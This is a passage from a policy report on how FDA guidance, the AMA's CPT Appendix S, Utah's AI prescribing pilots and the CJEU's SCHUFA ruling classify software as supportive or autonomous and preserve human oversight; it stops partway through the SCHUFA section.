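The rule on images and signals overlaps heavily with the rule on medical information. Every function in FDA's list of device examples that fails the medical-information rule also fails the other. Whether software passes can depend on how often someone takes a measurement. Software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood tests can pass, while software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings fails. FDA accepts that there is a continuum between infrequent and frequent measurement, and gives examples rather than a cut-off.

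These data rules have little to do with the clinician's role. A program that marks suspicious spots on an X-ray is a device no matter how carefully a radiologist checks them. FDA justifies this partly by its many years of regulating such products as devices. "Non-device" is therefore a narrower category than "supportive". For example, the sepsis alert from the earlier sections is supportive, but FDA considers it a device function.

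The independent review criterion comes closest to a test of human oversight. FDA recommends that developers state who should use the software and for which patients, identify the data it needs, explain in plain language how they built and tested it, and show the details of the individual case. But a developer could meet the criterion with clear documents that busy doctors never open, because it only tests whether the software makes review possible. FDA notes that some developers may need usability testing, which would at least show whether doctors can find and understand the explanation.

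Language models make independent review harder because a model's fluent explanation of a recommendation may not describe how the model reached it. FDA's guidance offers little help, since it mentions AI only once, in a list of methods that a developer might describe. The law firm Covington noted that FDA had not explained how newer products, such as medical chatbots for clinicians, could meet the criteria.

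### What FDA changed in January 2026

FDA published the new guidance on 6 January 2026, replacing a version from 2022, and issued a minor correction on 29 January. The biggest change concerns software that gives one answer instead of a list. In 2022, FDA treated a single, specific output as a reason to regulate the software as a device. It now "intends to exercise enforcement discretion", meaning it does not plan to enforce the device rules, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

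Lawyers describe this change differently. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, software that gives a single recommendation can now fall outside the device definition. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that such software still fails the recommendation rule and that FDA is choosing not to regulate it. The guidance supports their reading. The difference could matter to a company later, because FDA can reverse that choice without any change in the law.

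FDA illustrates the policy with pairs of similar products:

| FDA does not plan to enforce device rules | FDA still regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts such an event within the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a specific antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotic use | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
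| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends a care pathway for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |

The heart and transplant scores don't fit the stated policy well, since a percentage isn't a treatment option and there is no list to choose it from. FDA seems to have included them because it has softened its position on risk scores. The 2022 guidance said that software giving a risk score for a specific disease failed the recommendation rule. Gonzalez and Newberger note that FDA deleted this statement but did not say that risk scores can pass.

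FDA also changed its main reason for treating software for urgent decisions as a device. In 2022 the reason was that such software did more than support a professional's judgement. Now the main reason is that a clinician who must act quickly is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. Covington concluded that the overall policy is the same, because the software remains a device either way. The new reason is better, though, because it connects the rule to the time a person needs to oversee the software.

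Two smaller changes help developers. FDA no longer asks whether clinicians normally discuss a type of information with each other or with patients, as long as well-understood and accepted sources support its relevance. It also wants explanations to put the most useful details first and avoid overloading the reader. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to let companies disclose less about proprietary algorithms.

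### Arguments about the relaxation

When a patient had only one sensible treatment, the 2022 guidance required a developer to add other options or accept regulation as a device. Covington argues that this made it hard to follow both FDA's interpretation and good clinical practice. The extra options could also be dangerous, because a hurried doctor might pick one of them. Critics of the 2022 guidance also thought that FDA had read too much into the plural "recommendations" in the statute. Marty Makary, then FDA's commissioner, presented the new guidance as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

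Some critics want FDA to go further. Cooley points out that physicians routinely make urgent decisions, and that FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single paper from 2004. That is little evidence, but the trials with deliberately wrong advice in the previous section show that the concern is justified. They give less support to FDA's more specific view that urgency makes the bias worse.

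The main objection to the relaxation is that nobody outside the company has to check the software before doctors use it. Gonzalez and Newberger agree that FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but they worry about risk scores and likely diagnoses that developers have not properly validated, and they question whether FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety. Epic's first sepsis model, for example, spread before outsiders discovered its weaknesses. FDA would treat a sepsis alert as a device, but a score for a slower disease could have similar faults that take longer to discover.

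FDA has also left important terms vague. It does not define "clinically appropriate", so the developer makes the first judgement about whether a patient has only one good option. If the developer is wrong, the doctor may never see the alternative. FDA also does not say when a decision becomes urgent. Software that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours is a device, and FDA does not enforce its device rules against software that makes long-range predictions, but a company whose software predicts 30 days ahead has to guess how FDA will treat it.

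Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) raises another complaint, that FDA issued the guidance without first asking for public comment, although changes of this size would normally require it. The firm thought this might allow a legal challenge. It also gave a possible explanation for the omission, that FDA did not consider the changes very large.

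The relaxation seems reasonable for a recommendation that a doctor can compare with a published guideline. It is harder to defend for a risk score, because a doctor who knows which inputs went into the score still cannot tell whether 12% should have been 25%. Checking this requires data on many patients, which a review before sale would examine.

### The AMA's billing categories

The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the set of codes that US doctors use to report their services to insurers. An appendix to CPT sorts medical software by what the software produces and how clinicians use the result. The appendix is meant to help applicants for new codes describe their services consistently, and it does not affect whether FDA must review a product. The AMA's CPT Editorial Panel revised the appendix in May 2026.

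The AMA's *CPT Appendix S* classifies software as assistive, augmentative or autonomous, and divides the autonomous category into three levels. The table adds the closest match in the three-label scheme.

| AMA category | What the software produces | What the clinician does | Closest of the three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Relevant data, without a new score or a conclusion | Interprets the data and writes a report | Supportive |
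| Augmentative | A new score, index or classification | Uses it in managing the patient | Supportive |
| Autonomous, Level I | A definitive diagnosis or a specific recommendation | Accepts or rejects it | Supportive |
| Autonomous, Level II | A recommendation that will take effect | Can cancel it beforehand | Autonomous |
| Autonomous, Level III | An action that starts automatically | Reviews the results and can intervene | Autonomous |

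The AMA calls Level I software autonomous because it reaches a conclusion without a clinician's involvement. This report classifies it as supportive because a person is still in the loop. The conclusion changes nothing for the patient until a physician or another qualified professional uses their judgement to implement or reject it. A hospital manager who sees "autonomous" in the description of a service could easily assume that no such review takes place.

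The AMA defines "automatically" to cover only the algorithm's work in getting from input to output, which helps explain its choice of words. In terms of the four functions that Parasuraman and colleagues separated, Level I software fully automates the analysis, but a person still selects the action.

Compared with the 2025 edition, the new one puts more weight on the machine's output and less on its work, such as detecting, analysing or interpreting data. Augmentative software must now produce something beyond a sum, an average or a measurement. Developers must validate the result against a measure already in clinical use or, if the result is new, show that it affects how doctors manage patients. Augmentative software no longer always requires a physician's interpretation and report. The AMA notes that existing codes typically cover the physician's work, so doctors may not receive a separate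 payment for a useful new score.

According to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, the panel has accepted 43 codes classified under the scheme for code years 2021 to 2028. Only one AI code existed when the panel first considered the scheme in 2021. The 43 codes cover all the categories, so the total doesn't show how many products are autonomous. The codes are also weak evidence that the products work, because most codes for AI services start in a temporary class for collecting data on new technologies. Permanent codes need stronger clinical evidence.

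### Three products, step by step

The AMA gives definitions but no procedure for applying them. Discoveries in Health Policy's *Appendix S from A to Z* (2026), a blog post that consists mostly of reviews by ChatGPT and Claude, reconstructs one from the text. In simplified form, it has three steps:

1. Does the software produce a new score, index or category that goes beyond simple arithmetic? If not, it is assistive.
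2. Does it also reach its own diagnosis or recommend specific treatment? If not, it is augmentative.
3. If it does, what happens next? At Level I a clinician must agree before anything happens. At Level II a clinician can cancel the action before it starts, and at Level III the action continues unless a clinician intervenes.

**Retinal screening.** Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and cause blindness, so people with diabetes need regular eye checks. A screening system analyses photographs of the retina and reports whether the patient should see an eye specialist. The result is a new category, so the system moves past the first step. The software reaches this result without a doctor reading the photographs, so it is autonomous. It is Level I because it does not book the appointment or begin treatment. The AMA's *Appendix S* (2025) already used retinal imaging, code 92229,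 as its example of autonomous software, and according to the blog, the new edition labels it Level I.

FDA's criteria lead to a simpler answer. The software analyses a medical image, so it is a device.

A family doctor using this system is a much better check on the referral than on the diagnosis. The doctor can decide not to refer a patient, perhaps because the patient saw a specialist last week, but may be unable to tell from the photographs whether the software missed something.

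In an FDA example, software predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from their weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for a hormone linked to heart strain. The risk score is new information rather than an average of the inputs, and the software doesn't give a diagnosis or recommend a treatment, so it is augmentative if its developer has the evidence the AMA requires. If it also recommended a particular drug, it would be autonomous at Level I, even though the doctor would still make the decision.

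FDA would regulate a 24-hour version of the score but not the long-range one, as the earlier table of paired products shows. The AMA would put both versions in the same category, because its categories do not depend on how urgent the prediction is.

Other heart software is harder to classify. The AMA's 2025 table gave the label "assistive" to an algorithm that assesses the risk of heart dysfunction from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The blog reports that this classification has not changed. But the AMA now gives "risk for" as typical wording for assistive software and "risk scores" as a typical augmentative output. A developer might be able to move software from one category to the other by rewording its report.

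UpDoc is an app that gives adults with type 2 diabetes instructions about their insulin under a treatment plan their health care provider has specified. FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025 as a drug dose calculator. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* explains that patients talk to a language model, but a fixed algorithm works out the dose. UpDoc is a device because it advises patients, and FDA's exemption covers only advice to professionals.

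A dose is both a new number and a specific treatment instruction, so the program passes the first two steps and is autonomous. CPT code 0740T covers setting up this general kind of service, which AAPC's *CPT® 0740T, Under Remote Insulin Dose Calculation and Monitoring System* describes as a "remote autonomous algorithm–based recommendation system". The level is less clear. The program is Level I if a doctor has to approve every dose change, but Level III fits better if the app sends instructions under the agreed plan and the doctor steps in only when something goes wrong.

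Even then, the patient, not the software, injects the insulin, and can refuse to. The AMA defines its levels by what a physician or other professional does, and leaves out the patient. Under the three-label scheme, the app could be supportive if the patient counts as the person who decides, or autonomous if only the doctor does.

### Missing decision rules

The reviews in *Appendix S from A to Z* praise the new text but object that it describes categories without giving rules for choosing between them. The reviews' authorship is a reason to check their factual claims, but several of their arguments hold up when tested against the AMA's wording.

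Retinal screening software, for example, outputs "refer" or "don't refer", which is a classification. The AMA allows augmentative software to produce classifications, so the system seems to be autonomous because no physician has to interpret the image. One review therefore argues that the AMA is mixing two criteria, the type of output and the physician's role. The two usually put a product in the same category, but when they don't, the developer won't know which one counts.

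The border between Levels II and III is also unclear. Suppose software warns a doctor and then acts after 30 seconds unless the doctor objects. The doctor can cancel the action, as at Level II, but it goes ahead if nobody intervenes, as at Level III. The AMA requires a "reasonable opportunity" to stop a Level II action, and 30 seconds could be enough for a doctor at the bedside but too short for one who is with another patient.

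Another complaint is that the AMA does not define AI, even though it tells applicants to consult the appendix if their service is "AI-enabled". Panel members could therefore disagree about whether a product needs classifying at all. The problem is limited to that decision, because a product's category depends on its output. A simple formula and a neural network that produce the same score belong in the same category.

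Loose rules also have an advantage. Prose lets the panel judge each application, while a flow chart would commit it to answers about products it has never seen. But this flexibility makes the outcome harder for applicants to predict. Publishing the reasoning behind difficult classifications might be a workable compromise.

### FDA's proposal for two scales

In August 2026 FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and took comments until 19 October. The paper is explicitly neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy, but one of its ideas would address a gap in the AMA's categories, which are based on what software does and not on how much harm a mistake could cause.

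Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the idea in detail. One scale grades how independently the software acts. It starts with general information, then moves to information that directs someone to act, action under a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous action. The other scale grades the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. FDA would expect more evidence as either rises. Software that prescribes antibiotics by itself for a confirmed strep throat would rank below software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke by itself. (Utah already lets software issue some prescriptions under a state waiver.)

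Software that only gives advice can also rank as high risk. Telling a patient with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department only provides information, but a mistake could kill the patient. FDA would look at the substance of such advice, and adding "talk to your doctor" would not make it less directive.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales but says that companies and reviewers have no consistent basis for placing a product on them. The Chamber asks for objective criteria and worked examples. It also warns that if a small change in a product's position brings much heavier requirements, companies will design products to stay on the lighter side of the boundary instead of designing them to reduce risk. The Chamber represents device makers, who would benefit from lighter requirements, but the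 reviewers found much the same weakness in the AMA's text.

FDA suggests that software for patients may belong higher on the consequences scale, because patients often can't check its output. The Chamber instead wants FDA to consider whether a qualified person reviews the output before anyone acts on it. For an app like UpDoc, that would mean considering whether a clinician sees the advice before the patient follows it.

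### Approving changes in advance

A developer can retrain or replace a product's model without changing the product's place in any of these schemes. FDA handles such changes to devices through a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer specifies the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what results they must achieve. If FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. The head of Innolitics has compared this to software development in which "you're getting your tests pre-approved".

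Suppose the maker of a retinal screening system expects to retrain it every year on new photographs. Its plan might require each new version to find at least as many cases of eye disease as the old one on a fixed set of test images, without referring more healthy people to specialists. A version that passes can go to clinics. The plan would not cover a change that lets the system detect a different disease, which FDA would have to review separately.

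The plan governs adaptation and doesn't determine whether a doctor approves each result. A Level III system could run on a locked model, and an assistive program could get a new version every month under an authorised plan.

A change control plan works best for updates that people can describe and test beforehand. Writing one is harder for an agent that keeps learning from each patient, because its maker may not know what it will learn. Similarly, when a product is built on another company's language model, the supplier may update the model on its own schedule, and the device maker may not find out in time to test it. In its discussion paper, FDA asks how to handle this. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate fixed model versions and advance notice of changes.

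FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the manufacturer monitors it closely afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies bring such products to market, strongly favours this. It argues that a study before launch tests one version at one time, whereas monitoring can catch later failures. That is true, but monitoring detects some of those failures only after they have affected patients.

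Software that meets the four criteria isn't a device, so it needs no change control plan. Its developer can replace the model without asking FDA, as long as the new version still meets the criteria. The exemption relies on a clinician to review each recommendation, but that clinician would have difficulty noticing a slight decline in the software from one month to the next.

### The four questions for UpDoc

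1. Who selects the action? The health care provider sets the treatment plan, and the fixed algorithm selects each dose within it. The language model doesn't decide whether to change the dose, although it could still cause trouble if it misunderstood a patient or explained an instruction badly.

2. Who carries it out? The patient takes the insulin.

3. When can a person stop or reverse it? The patient can refuse or call the clinic before injecting. The provider can change the plan, which affects later doses. Nobody can take back insulin once it is in the body, though sugar can counteract low blood glucose if someone notices in time.

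4. Does behaviour change after deployment, and who approves the change? The dose can change from week to week, but only because the same rules are responding to new information. UpDoc's developer can also change the software. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists a predetermined change control plan as part of the application, and the database entry *K253281 UpDoc* records it as authorised. FDA has therefore approved some future changes in advance, while the provider remains responsible for changes to the patient's treatment plan.

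## Utah's AI prescribing pilots

Utah is testing medical software whose role is due to change from supportive to autonomous as physicians check less of its work. Doctronic, a health technology company, makes an AI system that assesses whether patients can renew their prescriptions. At first, a physician must approve each renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. If the results are good enough, physicians will review renewals only after they go to the pharmacy, and later only a sample of them. A second company, Nolla Health, has begun a similar pilot in which the software chooses new treatments for acne.

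### Regulatory mitigation agreements

Utah normally lets only licensed professionals prescribe. In 2024 its legislature created an office for AI policy that can relax a state rule for one company for a limited time, under a regulatory mitigation agreement. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the field must also sign the agreement. In medicine, that agency is usually the Division of Professional Licensing. A pilot lasts up to 12 months, with up to two extensions of 12 months each, and the office can end it at any time. The main purpose is to find out whether the state should change the rule.

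The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets out Doctronic's terms. Despite the word "Draft" in its title, the parties signed it in October 2025. The licensing division promised not to treat the software's renewals as unlicensed practice. It also promised not to pursue physicians for unprofessional conduct merely because their names appear on renewals they left to the AI. This is hard to reconcile with the office's public assurance that the licensing standards for responsible clinicians are "untouched". Patients keep their right to sue.

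Utah can't waive federal law. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that federal rules don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but that the FDA had signalled it didn't plan to intervene.

### How Doctronic renews a prescription

Suppose a man takes lisinopril for high blood pressure and has no refills left. He creates a free account, verifies his identity through an outside service and photographs his pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name on the label is his. It then looks up his prescription history in Surescripts, an electronic prescription network. If Surescripts has a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a physician licensed in Utah.

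If the records match, the software asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it is working, and whether he has had side effects, new illnesses or allergies. It also checks his other medicines for interactions. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, it can recommend another 30, 60 or 90 days at the same dose. It can't start a new drug or change the treatment, and the patient gets only a limited number of refills before he must see a clinician in person or by telehealth.

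The software must refer a case to a physician if the case is too complex, the information conflicts or the patient may have a problem with the medicine. The patient can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and can also send it to a Doctronic physician.

The original list of about 190 drugs included statins, antidepressants, inhalers and birth control. It left out controlled substances and injectable drugs.

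### From approving every prescription to checking a sample

The agreement has three phases. Physicians approve each renewal before it is issued for the first 250 patients, review each one after it is issued for the next 1,000, and then review 5–10% of renewals each month. The agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no minimum rate for moving to the next phase.

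The state has since tightened the first threshold. Doctronic could originally advance after 250 prescription renewals in total, or little more than one for each drug on the list. It now needs 250 within a medication group before that group can advance, and the office must still approve it. This is much better, although a group can contain drugs with very different risks. The original list puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban, a stronger blood thinner, so if the state uses those classes as its groups, the 250 renewals could be mostly for aspirin.

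Nolla's software has a harder job because it diagnoses the patient as well as choosing the treatment. It can prescribe only medicines that patients put on their skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It must block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported lower thresholds than Doctronic's:

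| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew an existing prescription | Diagnose acne and prescribe a first treatment |
| Physician approves every prescription in advance | First 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions in each medication group | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Physician reviews a sample | 5–10% each month | Weekly |

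The state's own description of acne prescribing is stricter in some respects. Two independent physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage. To advance, the company needs at least 95% agreement between physicians and the AI, and no missed "hard stops", such as a prescription for a pregnant patient. The state requires this record "across hundreds of cases", which doesn't fit well with advancing after 100 patients. It also describes the final stage as a monthly audit of at least 10% of cases, not a weekly sample.

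### What 100, 250 or 500 cases can show

If the software makes a serious error in a fraction p of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Cases with no serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Serious errors per 10,000 prescriptions at that rate |
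|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 24 |

The true error rate could be far below the bound, or even zero. But 250 clean cases are too few to show whether the software makes a serious error once in 100 prescriptions or once in 100,000. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean cases. A single serious error among 250 cases would raise the bound from 1.2% to about 1.9%.

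The acceptable upper bound depends on how much harm an error could do. A poor choice of acne cream will usually do less damage than wrongly renewing a blood thinner, which is some reason for Nolla's lower thresholds. Nolla's record on hard stops needs a separate calculation, though, because only some patients should trigger one. If 10 of the first 100 patients should trigger a hard stop and the software catches all 10, the upper bound on its miss rate is still about 26%.

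Even these bounds are too optimistic if the cases aren't independent. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that many patients quickly return for a second or third prescription. Since the threshold now counts prescriptions, 250 prescriptions may come from far fewer than 250 people. If the software misinterprets one patient's kidney disease, it could make the same mistake with each of that patient's drugs.

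The first patients may also be healthier or better at describing their symptoms than people who use the AI service once it becomes routine, because they volunteered for it. An absence of problems among them would be weaker evidence of safety for an older patient with several illnesses and incomplete records. Pavelle hopes to add injectable diabetes drugs, but the existing results would provide little evidence about those.

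Finally, the calculation counts only errors that a reviewer notices. If physicians catch half of the serious errors, a clean record over 250 cases gives an upper bound of 2.4% on the serious error rate instead of 1.2%. Physicians mostly see the history that the software collected, so if it never asked about black stools, a possible sign of internal bleeding, the file may not show a problem. Automation bias could make such omissions easier to miss. Some harms appear weeks after the review, and physicians will find them only if somebody follows up with the patient.

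### What the first reviews found

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of Doctronic's pilot. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two supported renewal in 97% of cases. For every 1,000 requests, these percentages give:

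| AI's recommendation | Physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First wanted more information, second agreed with the AI | 43 |
| Renew | Neither supported renewal yet | 22 |
| Refer to a physician | Referral was appropriate | 193 |
| Refer to a physician | Referral was too cautious | 87 |

The 97% agreement rate is less impressive than it looks because the second physician reviewed only cases in which the first had hesitated, so the extra review could raise the rate but not lower it. The 91% figure is more useful for judging what would happen without advance approval. On these figures, 65 renewals per 1,000 requests would have gone to a pharmacy before a physician could ask for more information. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives confirmatory laboratory results as an example of the information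 physicians wanted.

Few of these disagreements seem to have involved much danger. Doctronic rated them from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in an update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it had heard of no serious safety incidents. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards greatly reduced the risk to ordinary users.

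Utah officials reported in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This comparison is sensible because doctors also differ about renewals, but two doctors who read the same incomplete history can agree and both be wrong. Fierce Healthcare noted that the sample was small and that the data came from Doctronic's own physicians. The state has started an independent review.

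Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), a blog post, called the results "very reasonable" and quoted the state's view that excessive caution is welcome in a new system. The office added that it wasn't "rushing" to reduce that caution. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Approving more might save patients unnecessary appointments, but it would make the earlier results weaker evidence about the system in use.

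### The medical board's demand for suspension

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent a letter strongly recommending that the state suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They also objected to treating refills as routine paperwork, because each one is a chance to adjust a dose, look for side effects and check that the drug still works. Without that reassessment, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

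The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They said several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and noted that the board's role is advisory. They invited the board to examine the results and help assess future proposals.

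The state's argument is good for the first phase but doesn't show that the later phases are safe. Those phases worried Carney and Tipton, who wrote to the board on behalf of the American College of Physicians. They urged it to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence showed them to be safe and effective. The board and the state have since set up a joint working group.

The board may also have been comparing the pilot with better care than many patients get. In its *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy argued that clinicians often approve refills from a queue with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can also give some emergency refills without the prescriber's approval. If a patient would otherwise run out of medicine, a careful automated renewal could be safer.

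### Records, liability and riskier drugs

The memorandum was mainly about whether Doctronic should have to obtain a patient's full health record. Surescripts shows which medicines the patient has received, but it may not reveal failing kidneys, low blood pressure or a new diagnosis. The office considered three options:

- require either the full record or a free telehealth appointment before the AI can renew a prescription
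- recommend these to the patient, and record the reason if the patient declines
- leave the pilot unchanged

The office chose the second option. A strict requirement could exclude people with no regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. The office admitted that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats, and that emergency doctors and pharmacists have other information, such as findings from a physical examination or their own knowledge of the patient.

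Two of the office's arguments for the weaker requirement are less convincing. It relied partly on physicians approving every renewal, but that protection ends after the first phase. It also described the drug list as already excluding medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet the same memorandum proposed laboratory checks for several drugs on the list. The office wanted these changes:

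- Flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, should come off the list.
- Before each refill of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the software should ask about bleeding, other medicines and planned procedures. The first supply should last only 30 days, with a physician visit at about day 90 and reviews twice a year after that. Current laboratory results should be on file.
- The software should not renew short, tapering courses of steroids by itself. Patients on long-term prednisone should see a physician at day 60 and then every three months.
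- Patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic, should have a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill and see a physician at day 90.

The office later removed flecainide and butalbital, an ingredient in a headache medicine. Its other proposals would keep some human oversight of riskier drugs even after physicians stop approving each renewal.

Liability was another problem. In its terms of service, Doctronic said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice," denied that its services created a doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted Doctronic to remove the malpractice clause and exempt AI renewals from the other two terms. The office now says that its agreements bar companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, and that companies must insure themselves or carry malpractice insurance.

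These changes partly address criticism by Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law. TechTarget reports that she found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries. She also warned that a company can change its software significantly after approval without the same scrutiny.

### Where the pilots stood in December 2026

Both pilots appear to be in their first phase. No public report describes either company's software issuing a prescription without a physician approving it first. Most of the evidence comes from the state and the companies, and it is weaker for the last few months of 2026.

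The state confirmed in April that physicians were approving every renewal in Doctronic's pilot, and Pavelle said the same in Fierce Healthcare's article, seven months into the pilot. Fortune (2026) had reported in January that Doctronic's AI was prescribing with "no doctor required", but that describes a later phase of the plan. The agreement's first term ended in October, and the office does not appear to have announced an extension or a move to the second phase, so the pilot may have paused or ended.

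Nolla's pilot is newer, announced by Utah on 5 October. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reported later that month that the AI was prescribing for some patients. Vohnoutka (2026) covered the pilot in November in *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State*. That headline is accurate but easy to misread, because although the patient doesn't meet a doctor, a physician still has to approve the prescription in the first stage. Nolla doesn't seem to have announced that it has passed 100 patients.

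### The four questions in each phase

The answers are similar for both companies, although Nolla's software selects a new treatment and Doctronic's only continues an old one.

| | Approval in advance | Review of every case afterwards | Review of a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the action? | The physician, usually by accepting the AI's recommendation | The AI, unless it refers the case | The AI, unless it refers the case |
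| Who carries it out? | The prescription goes to the pharmacy once the physician approves it | The AI sends the prescription to the pharmacy | The AI sends the prescription to the pharmacy |
| When can a person stop or reverse it? | The physician can stop it before it reaches the pharmacy | The pharmacist or patient can stop it first, and the physician can step in later | As in the previous phase, but a physician never sees most prescriptions |
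| Does behaviour change, and who approves the change? | The company can update the software, and the state must approve changes to the written plan | The same | The same, but with fewer reviews to reveal a harmful change |

In every phase, a pharmacist dispenses the medicine and the patient takes it or applies it.

The system is supportive in the first phase and autonomous in the other two. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, it moves from level 5, where the computer acts if a person approves, to about level 7, where it acts and reports afterwards. On the AMA's scale, it moves roughly from Level I to Level III. A physician's name is on the prescription in all three phases, so the name alone doesn't show whether a physician reviewed the prescription.

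Sampling can miss even fairly common errors for a long time. Suppose the software issues 1,000 renewals a month and makes a serious error in 0.5% of them, or five a month. Finding no errors in 500 cases couldn't rule out that rate. A 5% sample would include one of the errors about every four months, and a 10% sample about every two. Patients and pharmacists might notice some of the others sooner, but the physician could no longer prevent the errors.

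The state can restore full review if something goes wrong. For pilots like Nolla's, the company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every case. But Doctronic's agreement does not require the AI to return to the first phase after an update. A company could qualify for less supervision with a cautious version and then replace it with one that refers fewer patients to a physician.

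## Credit scoring in Germany and the meaning of a decision

A credit agency calculates a score for how likely someone is to repay a loan, and a bank uses the score to decide whether to lend. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the bank relies on it heavily. Under this ruling, giving a bank employee the formal final say may not be enough to make the software a supportive agent.

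### The refused loan

SCHUFA is a private German company that supplies banks and other businesses with information about people's creditworthiness. It groups people who share characteristics and assumes that each person will behave as the rest of the group has. In a simplified example, if 92 of 100 people with similar records repaid their loans, the next person like them would get a score of 92%.

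The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, concerns a woman, OQ, whom a lender turned down after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the company for the data it held on her and told it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said its customers made the actual decisions about contracts.

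OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected her complaint in 2020. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score already counted as a decision.

### What Article 22 restricts

The question matters because of Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The CJEU read this as a general prohibition, which applies even if nobody invokes the right. There are three exceptions:

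- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to give their own view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. The CJEU held that a national law allowing such decisions must guarantee the same rights. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

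### Why the score was a decision

The prohibition applies only if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and its effect is serious enough. SCHUFA clearly produced its scores automatically. As for the effect, the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

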